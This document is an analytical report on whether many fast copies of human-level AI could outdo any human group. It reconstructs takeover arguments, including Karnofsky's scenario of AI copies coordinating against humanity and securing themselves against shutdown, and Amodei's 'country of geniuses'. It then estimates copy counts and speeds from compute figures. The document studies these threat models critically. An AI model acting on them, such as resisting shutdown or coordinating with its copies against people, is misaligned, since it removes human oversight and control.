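# Copying, speed and scale: whether AI is more dangerous than humans, and whether it breaks with the history of technology

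## The two claims and what they assume

Current artificial intelligence (AI) systems acquire their abilities by training on large amounts of data. Once a developer has trained a system, it can run copies on as many computers as are available. Human expertise grows far more slowly. A child takes nine months to gestate and then two to three decades to become productive in skilled work. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) cites a cost of 216,000 to 252,000 dollars for raising one American child to the age of 18. The result is one expert, who can pass the skill on only by teaching it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading AI system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the developer pays this only once. After that, it pays only for the computing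 that each copy uses.

Two claims rest on this contrast. One is that AI no more skilled than people could do harm that no person or human group could. The other is that this makes AI a break with the history of technology. Writers often make both together, but they are separate, and each depends on several assumptions.

### Weights, instances and agents

Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of many simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a *weight*. During *training*, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a file of weights that anyone who holds it can copy. Some developers release "open-weight" models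 by publishing this file for anyone to download, and nobody can recall it afterwards.

*Inference* is the use of the model after training. A language model handles text in *tokens*, pieces of about three quarters of an English word. At each step the computer runs the text so far through the weights, produces one more token, adds it to the text and repeats. Every token takes computing work, so running a copy of the file costs more than making one, which is nearly free. Much of the disagreement about how many copies could exist is over the cost of running them.

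An *instance*, or copy, is one running session of a model, with its own instructions and working memory. Many instances can share one set of weights. They start out the same and diverge as their sessions fill with different material, but this normally doesn't change the weights. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of how AI could contribute to a civilisational catastrophe, notes that information supplied during a session does not become lasting knowledge in the model, although the surrounding software may store it elsewhere. A million instances are therefore more like one trained person starting a million different working days than like a million people with different upbringings.

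An *agent* is an instance that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition that an agent works with little to no human oversight and may delegate tasks to other agents. The software around the model supplies the tools, longer-term memory and permissions, so the same weights can be used in a harmless chat window or in an agent that has access to a company's passwords.

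*Human-level AI* here means AI that can do roughly what a skilled person working remotely at a computer can do. No real system quite fits this description. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI abilities as "jagged", meaning that a system can excel on a difficult test and then fail at something basic. "Human-level" is still a useful simplification because it lets us ask what numbers and speed would add if AI were no more intelligent than people.

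### Where the list of digital advantages comes from

The idea predates language models. In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson considered an economy with "uploads", hypothetical human minds that run as software. In Sotala's account of the argument, employers would copy whichever mind would work for the lowest wage until demand for that kind of worker ran out, and wages would fall towards the cost of the hardware. The copies would control great wealth as a group, though each would be poor. In 2010 Carl Shulman considered how copies might co-ordinate. An upload might accept its own deletion as long as other copies of it survived, and a group of copies with that attitude, which Shulman called a "superorganism", could make sacrifices for one another that human groups rarely manage.

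Sotala brought these and other arguments together in 2012 in a list of four groups, and was careful to attach conditions to them.

| Group | Advantages over a human mind | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Faster thinking, more lines of thought at once, more memory | Continued progress in hardware |
| Self-improvement | Better algorithms, new specialised "mental modules", adjustable motivation | Minds that are easy to understand and modify |
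| Co-operation | Copyability, perfect co-operation, better communication, transfer of skills | Enough hardware for copying; modifiable minds for most of the rest |
| Human handicaps | Freedom from biases that distort human reasoning | Mostly modifiable minds |

Of the conditions, copyability holds for trained models almost exactly as described, but ease of understanding does not, because the inner workings of current models remain poorly understood. Developers can still change a model's behaviour by training it further, without understanding how it works.

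Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a group mostly at Google DeepMind, give a more recent list in *From AGI to ASI*. Their six advantages, all of which grow with computing power, are faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory, the ability to move between computers, lossless replication, and high-bandwidth sharing of experience between systems. Lossless replication here means copying the memory state as well as the program, so an operator could duplicate an instance halfway through a job along with everything it had accumulated. Their table doesn't include perfect co-operation. They raise extreme co-operation within large groups of similar systems only as one possible form that a society of advanced AIs might take, alongside market-like competition among very different ones. That seems right, because being easy to duplicate doesn't ensure that the duplicates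 will co-operate.

### The first claim, premise by premise

Writers rarely set the argument out in full. Reconstructed, it runs:

1. Duplicating a trained model is cheap.
2. Copies can run in numbers, and at speeds, that rival large human organisations or whole populations.
3. The work of the copies adds up.
4. The copies act together, or fail together.
5. The limits that have contained dangerous humans do not contain the copies.

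The conclusion is that human-level AI, without superintelligence, can do harm beyond any person or group.

Holden Karnofsky argued for this conclusion in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. Earlier writers had mostly attributed the danger to superintelligence, a machine that out-thinks everyone. Karnofsky thought AIs with roughly human abilities would be dangerous enough, because they could come to outnumber people and command more resources. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a similar scenario in which millions of AI instances each work at 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or all together. But each instance is also smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. The scenario covers premises 2 to 4, but it does not test the claim about human-level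 AI, because an unknown share of the danger comes from the instances' superior intelligence.

The phrase "without superintelligence" also needs clarifying. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually every task, and which may itself consist of millions of instances. On that definition, enough human-level copies working well together could be a superintelligence, and the first claim would be contradictory. The claim makes sense only if the phrase applies to each single instance. On that reading, no copy is cleverer than a capable person, and any superhuman ability comes from the number of copies, their speed and their organisation.

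Cheap duplication is the least contested of the five premises. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that once one AI exists at a given level of ability, its owner can copy the trained, "adult" system at minimal expense. The same page supports the second premise with a pattern from computing. At first, only the most expensive machines could recognise speech or draw three-dimensional graphics in real time, but that stage lasted only a few years. The number of copies of a human-level model that could run depends on hardware and cost, and published figures range from 12,000 to several hundred million on very different assumptions.

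The third premise is the first to raise serious doubts. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that an operator can start more instances without repeating the training, and that this differs from educating another human expert. But they argue that the comparison leaves out several limits. Each instance needs computation, memory, energy, communication and maintenance. Useful work often depends on local information, specialised tools and permissions, none of which comes with the weights. An instance may also lack an expert's judgement and experience. Running instances in parallel can increase the volume of work, but their outputs may not be independent and their co-ordination may be unreliable. They conclude that counting copies is "an inadequate measure of effective capability."

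This is a good objection to any argument that infers power from a headcount, but it does not show that the power is small. A thousand instances might achieve as much as three people, as much as a thousand, or, on work that divides neatly, more than a thousand, and the count alone doesn't show which. The doubt extends beyond sceptics. A note to the If Anyone Builds It page estimates that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at a time in August 2025 and compares them to a small nation, but puts little weight on the comparison because individual instances are unlikely ever to be very similar to individual people.

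Premise 4 joins two different ideas. To *act* together, instances need a common aim and some means of co-ordinating. Sotala argues that copies might find this easier than people do. In a large human group, each member gains from the common good whether or not they contribute, so each has an incentive to leave the effort to others. Identical copies with one set of goals and no interest in their own survival would have no such incentive. This is a claim about how someone might build such minds, and Sotala adds that uploads who co-operated no better than people do now could find copying a disadvantage. In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky stipulates co-ordination against humanity and asks the reader to see what follows.

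Instances need only share a flaw to *fail* together. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that deployments with the same model, data or infrastructure may share vulnerabilities, so that one weakness affects many applications. Shared weights make the copies less useful as a team, since a second opinion from the same model may repeat the first one's mistake. But they also make a simultaneous breakdown more likely, so someone who doubts premise 3 can still accept a version of the conclusion. If hospitals, banks and software firms all ran agents on one model with a defect, the same error could occur in all of them within an afternoon, without any plan or pooled labour. A deliberate campaign would require much more, because the instances would have to combine their work effectively and keep to one aim.

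The last premise is that AI would escape the limits that hold back a dangerous person. Such a person needs accomplices, who may refuse or inform, and can be arrested. The obvious counterpart for AI is switching off the servers. Karnofsky thinks a large enough population of AIs would probably find some way to secure itself against shutdown, but he calls the detailed account of how "necessarily speculative". This premise has the least support of the five, and without it the other four establish only that AI could be a large, fast workforce that people can still stop.

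### Capacity and inclination

All five premises are about what a population of copies could do. Whether the copies would do it is a separate question that needs other evidence. Both leading statements of the argument separate these questions. Karnofsky starts by supposing that "for some weird reason" people build AIs that unite against humanity. Amodei writes that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to, and treats whether it would choose to as the key question.

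The inclination can come from *misuse*, in which a person directs an AI to do harm, or from *misalignment*, in which the AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Amodei separates the two by asking first what the imaginary country of geniuses wants, and then who might hire it if its citizens were mercenaries who follow any instruction. Under misuse, one human can supply the common aim for all the copies, so that part of premise 4 is easy to establish, and the open question is whether safeguards stop the user. Under misalignment, the argument has to show that the copies would come to share an aim without anyone asking for it. An accident caused by a shared defect is neither misuse nor misalignment, because it can happen without any person or AI aiming at the harm.

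Numbers and speed multiply the effects of whatever an AI is inclined to do, good or bad. The same copies could patch security holes or help a criminal look for them.

In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky argues that the capacity to end civilisation should worry people before any analysis of motives, because very few things on Earth could do so even if they "tried". Sienicki and Sienicki set a stricter standard, dividing any route to catastrophe into steps, such as the first failure, its spread and the collapse of safeguards. They hold that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole route. The two positions are compatible, because we can judge from capacity how bad the worst case is, which is reason enough to study it, but not how likely it is.

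Capacity depends on a model's permissions as well as its weights. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that intelligence does not by itself confer physical, economic or political power. Two identical models can carry very different risks if one runs in an isolated test environment and the other can send money and run code. Any claim about what "the copies" could do therefore assumes that they have particular permissions.

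### The second claim

The claim that AI is a historical discontinuity can mean that AI abilities jump far ahead of their earlier trend, that the world economy moves to a new typical growth rate, that the technology differs in kind from all earlier ones, or that it spreads faster than societies can adjust. Each meaning needs its own evidence, because a leap in test scores doesn't prove faster economic growth, nor does rapid adoption of chatbots prove a leap in ability.

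In 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put forward one opposing view, that AI is a "normal technology". Genewein and colleagues describe this as the view that AI will have profound effects, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and at a pace that lets societies adapt. They consider this possible but lean towards expecting larger changes. They suggest that these may come as a series of transformations rather than one great step when human-level AI arrives. If so, "discontinuity" may be the wrong word even for these larger changes.

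Sienicki and Sienicki find claims that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology "difficult to sustain", since automated planning, learning from feedback and the copying of software all have long histories. A spreadsheet program, like an AI model, is a file that can run on any number of machines. On their account, the change is in the breadth of what people can copy, since one trained model can support many tasks and developers can readily connect it to tools, organisations and research. Whether this added breadth amounts to a break with the past depends on how much of human work it covers and how well, and the ease of copying does not establish either.

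Either claim could also be true without the other. AI abilities could rise slowly along a well-charted trend, with no jump, until the copies are numerous and skilled enough to be dangerous. Or copyable labour could make the world economy grow faster without giving any group of copies the means to do unprecedented harm.

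## How many copies can be run

Published estimates of how many copies could run differ by a factor of several thousand. Most of that gap comes from differences in what counts as one copy and whose computers are included.

### Why running is cheap compared with training

The unit of computing work is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation. To produce a token, a language model performs about two FLOP for each weight it uses, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about three times as many FLOP per token, because each forward pass through the network is followed by a backward pass, which calculates how every weight should change and takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass.

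Training a model takes only about three times as much computing per token as running it. Training uses so much computing in total because the model reads so many tokens. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, read about 300 billion tokens in training, using 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. With the same amount of computing, the finished model could write about 900 billion tokens. People think at roughly 380 words, or 500 tokens, a minute, so one person would need about 3,400 years without sleep to think that many.

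The developer still has the chips when training ends. If the chips took 100 days to train the model, they could also produce those 900 billion tokens in 100 days, which is as much as 12,000 people thinking around the clock. The 12,000 is the number of copies that could run at once, so it depends on how quickly the developer spends the training budget as well as on the 3,400 years of total work that the budget would buy.

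In practice the ratio is somewhat worse, because chips work less efficiently when they serve users. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes that chips reach 30 to 40 per cent of their rated speed in training but only about 10 per cent when serving users. At those rates, the 12,000 would shrink to three or four thousand.

The loss comes from memory, because a chip must fetch the weights for every token it generates and spends much of its time waiting for them. Operators reduce the waste by handling many sessions together, so that one fetch serves all of them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works this out for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The weights take up about 500 gigabytes, while each session with 8,000 tokens of input adds only about 0.28 gigabytes of working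 memory. In the idealised version of the calculation, total output keeps rising until the rack is serving about 870 sessions at once, after which further sessions only slow the others down. A single copy of the weights in one rack can therefore serve hundreds of instances.

### Karnofsky's calculation

The best-known estimate is in the Cold Takes essay. Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computing needed for human-level AI partly by comparison with biology. The calculation has four steps:

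1. Training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP.
2. Running one copy of it takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.
3. The training budget would therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
4. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is about 300 million years of work.

Karnofsky restates the result as "several hundred million copies for about a year each", or 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. If the training run had lasted 100 days, the same computers could run more than a billion copies at once for the next 100 days.

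Karnofsky chose both inputs from wide ranges. He assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, as a single system trained in a single run, and admits that Cotra's report does not literally predict this. His training figure is about ten times Cotra's central estimate of the computing available in that year. His figure for running a copy is about a tenth of her central estimate for that. He notes that using her central assumptions throughout would give a later date and an even larger population. The calculation also holds only if the developer turns all its training computers over to running copies, the computers work as efficiently at this as they did in training, and one copy does about as much as one person.

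The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI. That is 2,000 times less than the 10³⁰ FLOP assumed in step 1. Changing that figure alone to Grok 4's reduces the answer from 300 million years to about 160,000 years. The compute used in training has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace it would reach 10³⁰ FLOP in under five years, though growth may well slow before then.

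Another reason to expect a smaller number applies to language models. The computing used to train a model is enough to run it for about three times as many tokens as it read in training, so the years of work grow only as fast as the training data. Developers use additional computing most efficiently when they increase the model's size and its training data by about the same factor. With a hundred times as much computing, they would train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. Each copy would need ten times as much computing to run, so the total would be only ten times as many years of work.

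Applying this to the trends of 2023 gives a forecast for 2030. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would use about 33,000 times as much compute as GPT-3's, and the square root of that is about 180. GPT-3 was also trained on too little text for its size, which adds another factor of four. The result is about 2.5 million years of work. Allowing for the limited supply of text reduces this to 1.8 million, with a plausible range of 400,000 to 10 million.

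Even with Karnofsky's budget of 10³⁰ FLOP, this method would give 18 million years where his gives 300 million. The estimates differ because Karnofsky fixes the compute needed to run a model at a level inspired by the human brain, however large the training run, while this method assumes it grows with the model. Current evidence doesn't show which assumption is closer for a human-level system, since nobody knows how large such a model would have to be.

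### From instances to workers

All of these estimates have the same form:

number of copies = computing available ÷ computing that one copy needs

The divisor is harder to determine, because an instance that writes 50 tokens a second is not obviously equivalent to one worker, five, or a tenth of one. For comparisons with people, the more useful unit is the *human-equivalent worker*, the amount of AI computation needed to do as much of a given task as one person does in a working day.

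Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, made the most careful attempt at this unit. They first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 was producing, in two ways:

- **From the chips.** OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for inference, enough for around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which works out at 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
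- **From usage.** ChatGPT was sending around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for customers who connect their own software to the model, that is about 20 trillion tokens a day.

The two agree fairly well, and the combined estimate has a median of 19 trillion.

They then needed the number of tokens in a person's working day, and the two methods give different answers. One assumes that a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, which is roughly 240,000 tokens. Dividing by that gives 80 million workers, if a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a human one. The other method starts from software tasks that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has timed with human programmers. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens. An eight-hour day of such tasks therefore takes 800,000 to 8 million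 tokens, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

Epoch AI combines the two to get a median estimate of 7 million human-equivalent workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The upper end is 750 times the lower, so the median is only a rough guide. The estimate also covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do. OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, because most jobs include work that the model can't do however many tokens it uses.

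As a check, Epoch AI also tried an older method, which divides the available computing power by the brain's. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day would run only about 100,000 brains. Because these would work around the clock, they could fill about three times as many eight-hour jobs, which is still only about a twentieth of the median. This is weak evidence against the median, since estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain and a model that does a narrow set of tasks may need far less than a whole brain.

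The guess in *If Anyone Builds It* of about 200,000 running instances of GPT-5 looks far too low beside 7 million, though both figures are for the same model in almost the same month. Counting sessions rather than workers explains only part of the gap. At 35 tokens a second, 200,000 sessions would produce about 0.6 trillion tokens a day, against Epoch AI's 19 trillion. Spread over 4 billion messages a day, that is about 150 tokens per message, which is plausible for short chat replies but not for a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The note gives no derivation for its guess, so the Epoch AI figure deserves more weight.

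The "millions of instances" in Amodei's scenario would run on the computers that trained the model. He links the figure to the size of computing clusters expected by about 2027 but gives no calculation. Elsewhere in the essay he asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million people, which would correspond to 5 million instances each working ten times as fast as a person.

Newer figures don't change the order of magnitude for current systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Over the year, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development. If half of the year-end total went to inference, the October method would give about 13 million workers. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog,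 estimates only 6.8 million for the whole world in early 2026. One of its three methods divides the roughly 90 billion dollars a year that customers pay for AI services by the cost of one digital employee. This counts the workers customers are paying for, which can be far fewer than the chips could support.

### What the world's newest chips could run

The OpenAI estimates cover only one company. Epoch AI's compute-crunch analysis is the best basis for a worldwide worked example. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, describes the series as informal analysis that represents the views of individual authors.

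The estimate covers two kinds of Nvidia chip, the GB200 and GB300. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million of the first and 1.5 million of the second, together around 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The estimate gives the chips' total output if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a model that scores about as well on Epoch AI's index of capabilities as GPT-5 did in August 2025. The output is calculated for requests of three lengths, then adjusted to match 111 real test runs of a closely related model.

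Their totals become a number of instances once each instance has a speed. They take 35 tokens a second as the least that users find acceptable. Dividing by 35 gives:

| Input for each 1,000 tokens of output | Total output per second | Simultaneous instances at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (general use) | 20 billion tokens | about 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens (typical coding agent) | 6 billion tokens | about 170 million |
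| 128,000 tokens (long agent session) | 500 million tokens | about 14 million |

The same chips can run about forty times as many copies of the same model on short inputs as on long ones, because a longer input takes more computing to read and more memory to hold. This matters for the first claim because agents are the instances that would do anything dangerous, and an agent that has been working for hours has a long history to process. For agents on long tasks, 14 million is therefore a better estimate than 570 million, which applies to short exchanges with a chatbot.

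That number counts sessions. We can estimate the equivalent number of human workers from GPT-5's token use on the METR tasks, since the two models have similar ability. At 500 million tokens a second, the chips produce about 43 trillion tokens a day, enough for 5 to 54 million human-equivalent workers on tasks that such a model can do. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the range would be twelve times higher. This roughly combines two uncertain estimates, but it suggests that today's computers could already support a workforce the size of a country's for those tasks.

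The number of copies a developer would run also depends on what else it needs the chips for. Dean forecasts that in 2027 the leading AI company will have 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing but will use only 6 per cent of its share to run AI researchers. The rest will go to experiments, training, synthetic data and customers. He therefore expects the company to run 300,000 copies in early 2027 and 600,000 by the end of the year, each much faster than a person. If the company used all its computing to run copies, it could run about sixteen times as many. The details of the forecast assume that AI improves extremely fast, but Dean's forecast of total hardware has been roughly accurate so far. He expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million.

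The main estimates, side by side:

| Estimate | Computers included | What one copy is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes, for about 2036 | One 10³⁰ FLOP training budget | 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | About 300 million years of work |
| Trends of 2023 carried to 2030 | One 10²⁸ FLOP training budget | 500 tokens a minute | 1.8 million years of work |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's inference chips | One person's working day | 7 million (400,000 to about 300 million) |
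| Epoch AI, brain-based check | OpenAI's inference chips | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | About 100,000 |
| If Anyone Builds It, August 2025 | Whatever was running GPT-5 | One session | About 200,000 |
| Dean, for 2027 | 6 per cent of one company's chips | One fast session | 300,000 to 600,000 |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | About 40 per cent of the world's AI computing | 35 tokens a second | 14 to 570 million |

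### Models that think for longer

The most serious objection to the large numbers comes from a change in how developers improve their models. Until about 2024 they mainly made training runs bigger. Since then they have also used *inference scaling*, which means letting models do more computing on each task, usually by writing out long chains of reasoning before answering. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, written for the research organisation GovAI, points out that if a model needs 100 times as much computing per task to reach a given ability, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed, which comes to the same amount of work each day.

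This undermines the high ratio of training to running compute behind Karnofsky's calculation. That ratio depends on the ability being all in the weights, so that each use takes little computing. If his system had needed a hundred times as much computing to run at a human level, his 300 million years would have been 3 million.

Ord also concludes that if the first human-level systems need very large amounts of computing power for inference, they may at first cost more to run than a human employee earns. A developer could then show such a system to policymakers or study its safety for some time before many copies existed. The developer would also lack the profits that Karnofsky expects the copies to earn and spend on more hardware.

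On the METR tasks, GPT-5 already uses 100,000 to a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. A person thinks at roughly 30,000 tokens an hour, so the model uses about 3 to 33 times as many. This is why the task-based method gives so many fewer workers than the 80 million from thinking speed alone. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that an hour's debugging costs 1 to 10 dollars with GPT-5 and 50 to 100 dollars with a software engineer. For work that current models can do, Ord's expensive first phase either did not appear or ended quickly. It could still come with new abilities, where a model succeeds only after an enormous amount of computation.

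It is unclear how far inference scaling will go. Ord cites research in which ten times more inference improved performance as much as three to ten times more training, though the gains often levelled off after a few orders of magnitude. More recently, *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models now keep improving with far more computing per task than they used in training. If so, users with hard problems have good reason to run fewer instances and spend more on each.

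Two things can raise the number of copies again. First, developers can let a model think at length about many problems during training, then train another model on the results. The later model may reach the same answers with much less computing, so more copies can be run. Ord treats this as a separate path with less predictable consequences, including faster progress. Second, inference gets cheaper quickly once an ability exists. According to Epoch AI, the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Developers who can afford only a few thousand instances with a new ability could afford millions a year or two later.

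Inference scaling is therefore a strong reason to doubt that hundreds of millions of copies would exist on the day a human-level model is ready, but only a weak reason to doubt that large numbers would follow.

### Demand, and who has the chips

Most of the chips are already in use, though the estimates so far treat them as idle. Epoch AI calculates that the capacity to run a model like Kimi K2.6 is growing about 3.4-fold a year, as companies install more chips and the chips improve. Demand for tokens appears to be growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers.

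The level of demand is much less certain than its growth. One of Emberson and Sevilla's methods extrapolates from the heavy use of AI by staff at Meta and Apple to all software engineers who use AI daily, which gives a demand of between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. For short requests, the chips in their model could supply 20 billion tokens a second, well above the high estimate. If the trends in supply and demand continued, demand would catch up in about a year and a half on the high estimate and a little over four years on the low one. For long agent sessions, the high estimate of demand is already eight times the supply.

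When computing capacity is short, a developer that wanted to run 10 million extra agents would have to take chips from paying customers or its own research, or outbid other companies for them. This limits how suddenly a population of copies could appear more than how large it could grow. If human-level copies earned more per chip than any other use, their operator could outbid the rest of the market and use the earnings to buy new chips. Strong demand means that people are already paying for very large numbers of instances, though these are working on millions of unrelated tasks for different customers.

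No single developer controls most of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest probably runs open-weight models, smaller companies' models, and systems that aren't language models, such as the software that chooses what people see on Instagram. Dividing the world's chips by the number needed to run one instance therefore assumes that every owner has agreed to run the same model, or has lost control of their machines.

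Even the largest AI developers mostly rent their computing. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle own virtually all of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A developer that moved all its capacity to one purpose would therefore be using other companies' machines. But rented capacity can change hands quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, even though xAI is a direct competitor. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to use a growing share of the world's AI computing over the next few years. If their computing keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples, their combined share would rise from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent within five years.

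Smaller actors can run fewer copies, but still a substantial number. Epoch AI's median estimate of 7 million human-equivalent workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents comes to about 15 workers per chip, with a range from less than one to about 600. Someone who had the weights of a GPT-5-level model and rented 1,000 chips could run about 15,000 workers on the central estimate, or as few as 800 on the lowest. A thief or hobbyist who has the weights still needs the hardware to run a sizable workforce. A model the size of Kimi K2.6 does not fit on a single H100, so even one instance needs at least about six chips, and running instances efficiently takes considerably more.

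## How fast a copy works, and what does not speed up

For its worldwide count, Epoch AI assumed that each instance writes 35 tokens a second. An operator can choose a higher speed, but the same chips then run fewer instances.

### Serial speed and throughput

*Serial speed* is how fast one instance works through a chain of steps, measured in tokens per second. *Throughput* is how many tokens all the instances on a set of chips together produce per second. Throughput can rise without any increase in serial speed, just as a larger ferry carries more cars without getting any of them across sooner.

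A language model can process its whole input in parallel, but it must write its answer one token at a time, and the hardware must read the weights again for each token. All the sessions in a batch share each reading, so adding a session to a small batch slows the others very little.

Epoch AI gives formulas for this trade-off for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. To match real test runs, it assumes that the chips reach 65 per cent of their rated computing speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed, and lose another five thousandths of a second on every token to communication and other overheads. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, this works out at roughly:

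| Sessions at once | Tokens per second for each session | Tokens per second for the rack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 125 | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 105,000 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 360,000 |

Running 10,000 sessions at once on the rack instead of 100 makes each one about 3.5 times slower but multiplies the rack's total output by about 30, so a company that sells tokens has good reason to run its models slowly.

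Cutting the batch further gains little, since the overheads remain. *Speculative decoding*, which the table leaves out, is one way around this. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks the proposed tokens in a single pass, so one reading of the weights can yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this roughly triples output in the writing stage. An operator can also spread the model over more chips, so each has fewer weights to read. But the chips must then exchange results after every layer, and Cerebras (2026), a company that makes very large AI chips, points out that beyond some number of chips this exchange makes the model slower.

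Dean calculates that 1,000 chips of a type he expects in 2027 could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The second option makes each copy 30 times as fast but cuts total output to about a fifteenth. The same chips therefore can't give AI both the largest possible population and the highest possible speed at once.

### Comparison with human thought

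A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 8.4 tokens a second. An instance that writes 35 tokens a second is about four times as fast. Most published claims about AI speed use this kind of comparison.

Extending the trends of 2023 to 2030 gives about five times human speed, with a range from half to 20 times. Under the same forecast, an operator could make the model 25 times faster by accepting a fifth of the throughput, which would bring it to 125 times human speed. Dean's figures imply a considerably greater loss of throughput for the same gain in speed. He expects the leading company's copies to reach 50 times human speed, or about 430 tokens a second, by the end of 2027. Amodei gives 10 to 100 times for his "country of geniuses". A million instances at 50 times human speed would produce about 420 million tokens a second, before any loss of throughput from running fast.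 That is over four fifths of Epoch AI's estimate of what the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce in long agent sessions.

Equating tokens with thoughts is shaky, partly because the figure of 380 words a minute describes inner speech as it occurs, in clipped fragments. When the psychologist Rodney Korba expanded the fragments into full sentences, he got a rate of about 4,200 words a minute, or 93 tokens a second. By that measure, an instance running at 35 tokens a second thinks at less than half human speed.

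Models also seem to use more tokens on a job than people do. At 35 tokens a second, GPT-5 would need between 48 minutes and eight hours to write the tokens it typically uses on software work that takes a human an hour, so a model with four times a person's token speed might still finish after the person. Some of those tokens may be text the model read, and reading is much faster than writing. The comparison favours the model for other work, such as translation, where Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

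The machine's advantage is largest in reading. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, the rack needs about a thousandth of a second of computing to process 8,000 tokens, which a person would need about 20 minutes to read. The time needed to finish a task to a given standard is a better measure than any of these, but few people have published it.

### The fastest services in 2026

Ordinary AI services still run at a few times human thinking speed. In spot checks in spring 2026, Epoch AI measured about 30 to 35 tokens a second for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

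Developers now sell faster versions of the same models. Anthropic offers a "fast mode" for Claude Opus 5.5 that produces tokens up to 2.5 times as fast at a higher price, with no change to the model. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol runs at up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, 14 times its standard speed. That is about 90 times the speed of human thought, if thought is measured at 380 words a minute.

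Both of OpenAI's figures are maximums, and Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't disclose in its announcement how many requests reach them. At launch only a small group of customers had access. The evidence is better for Kimi K2.6, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. According to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026), this was 6.7 times as fast as the next-best cloud service running on ordinary AI chips, and 23 times the median.

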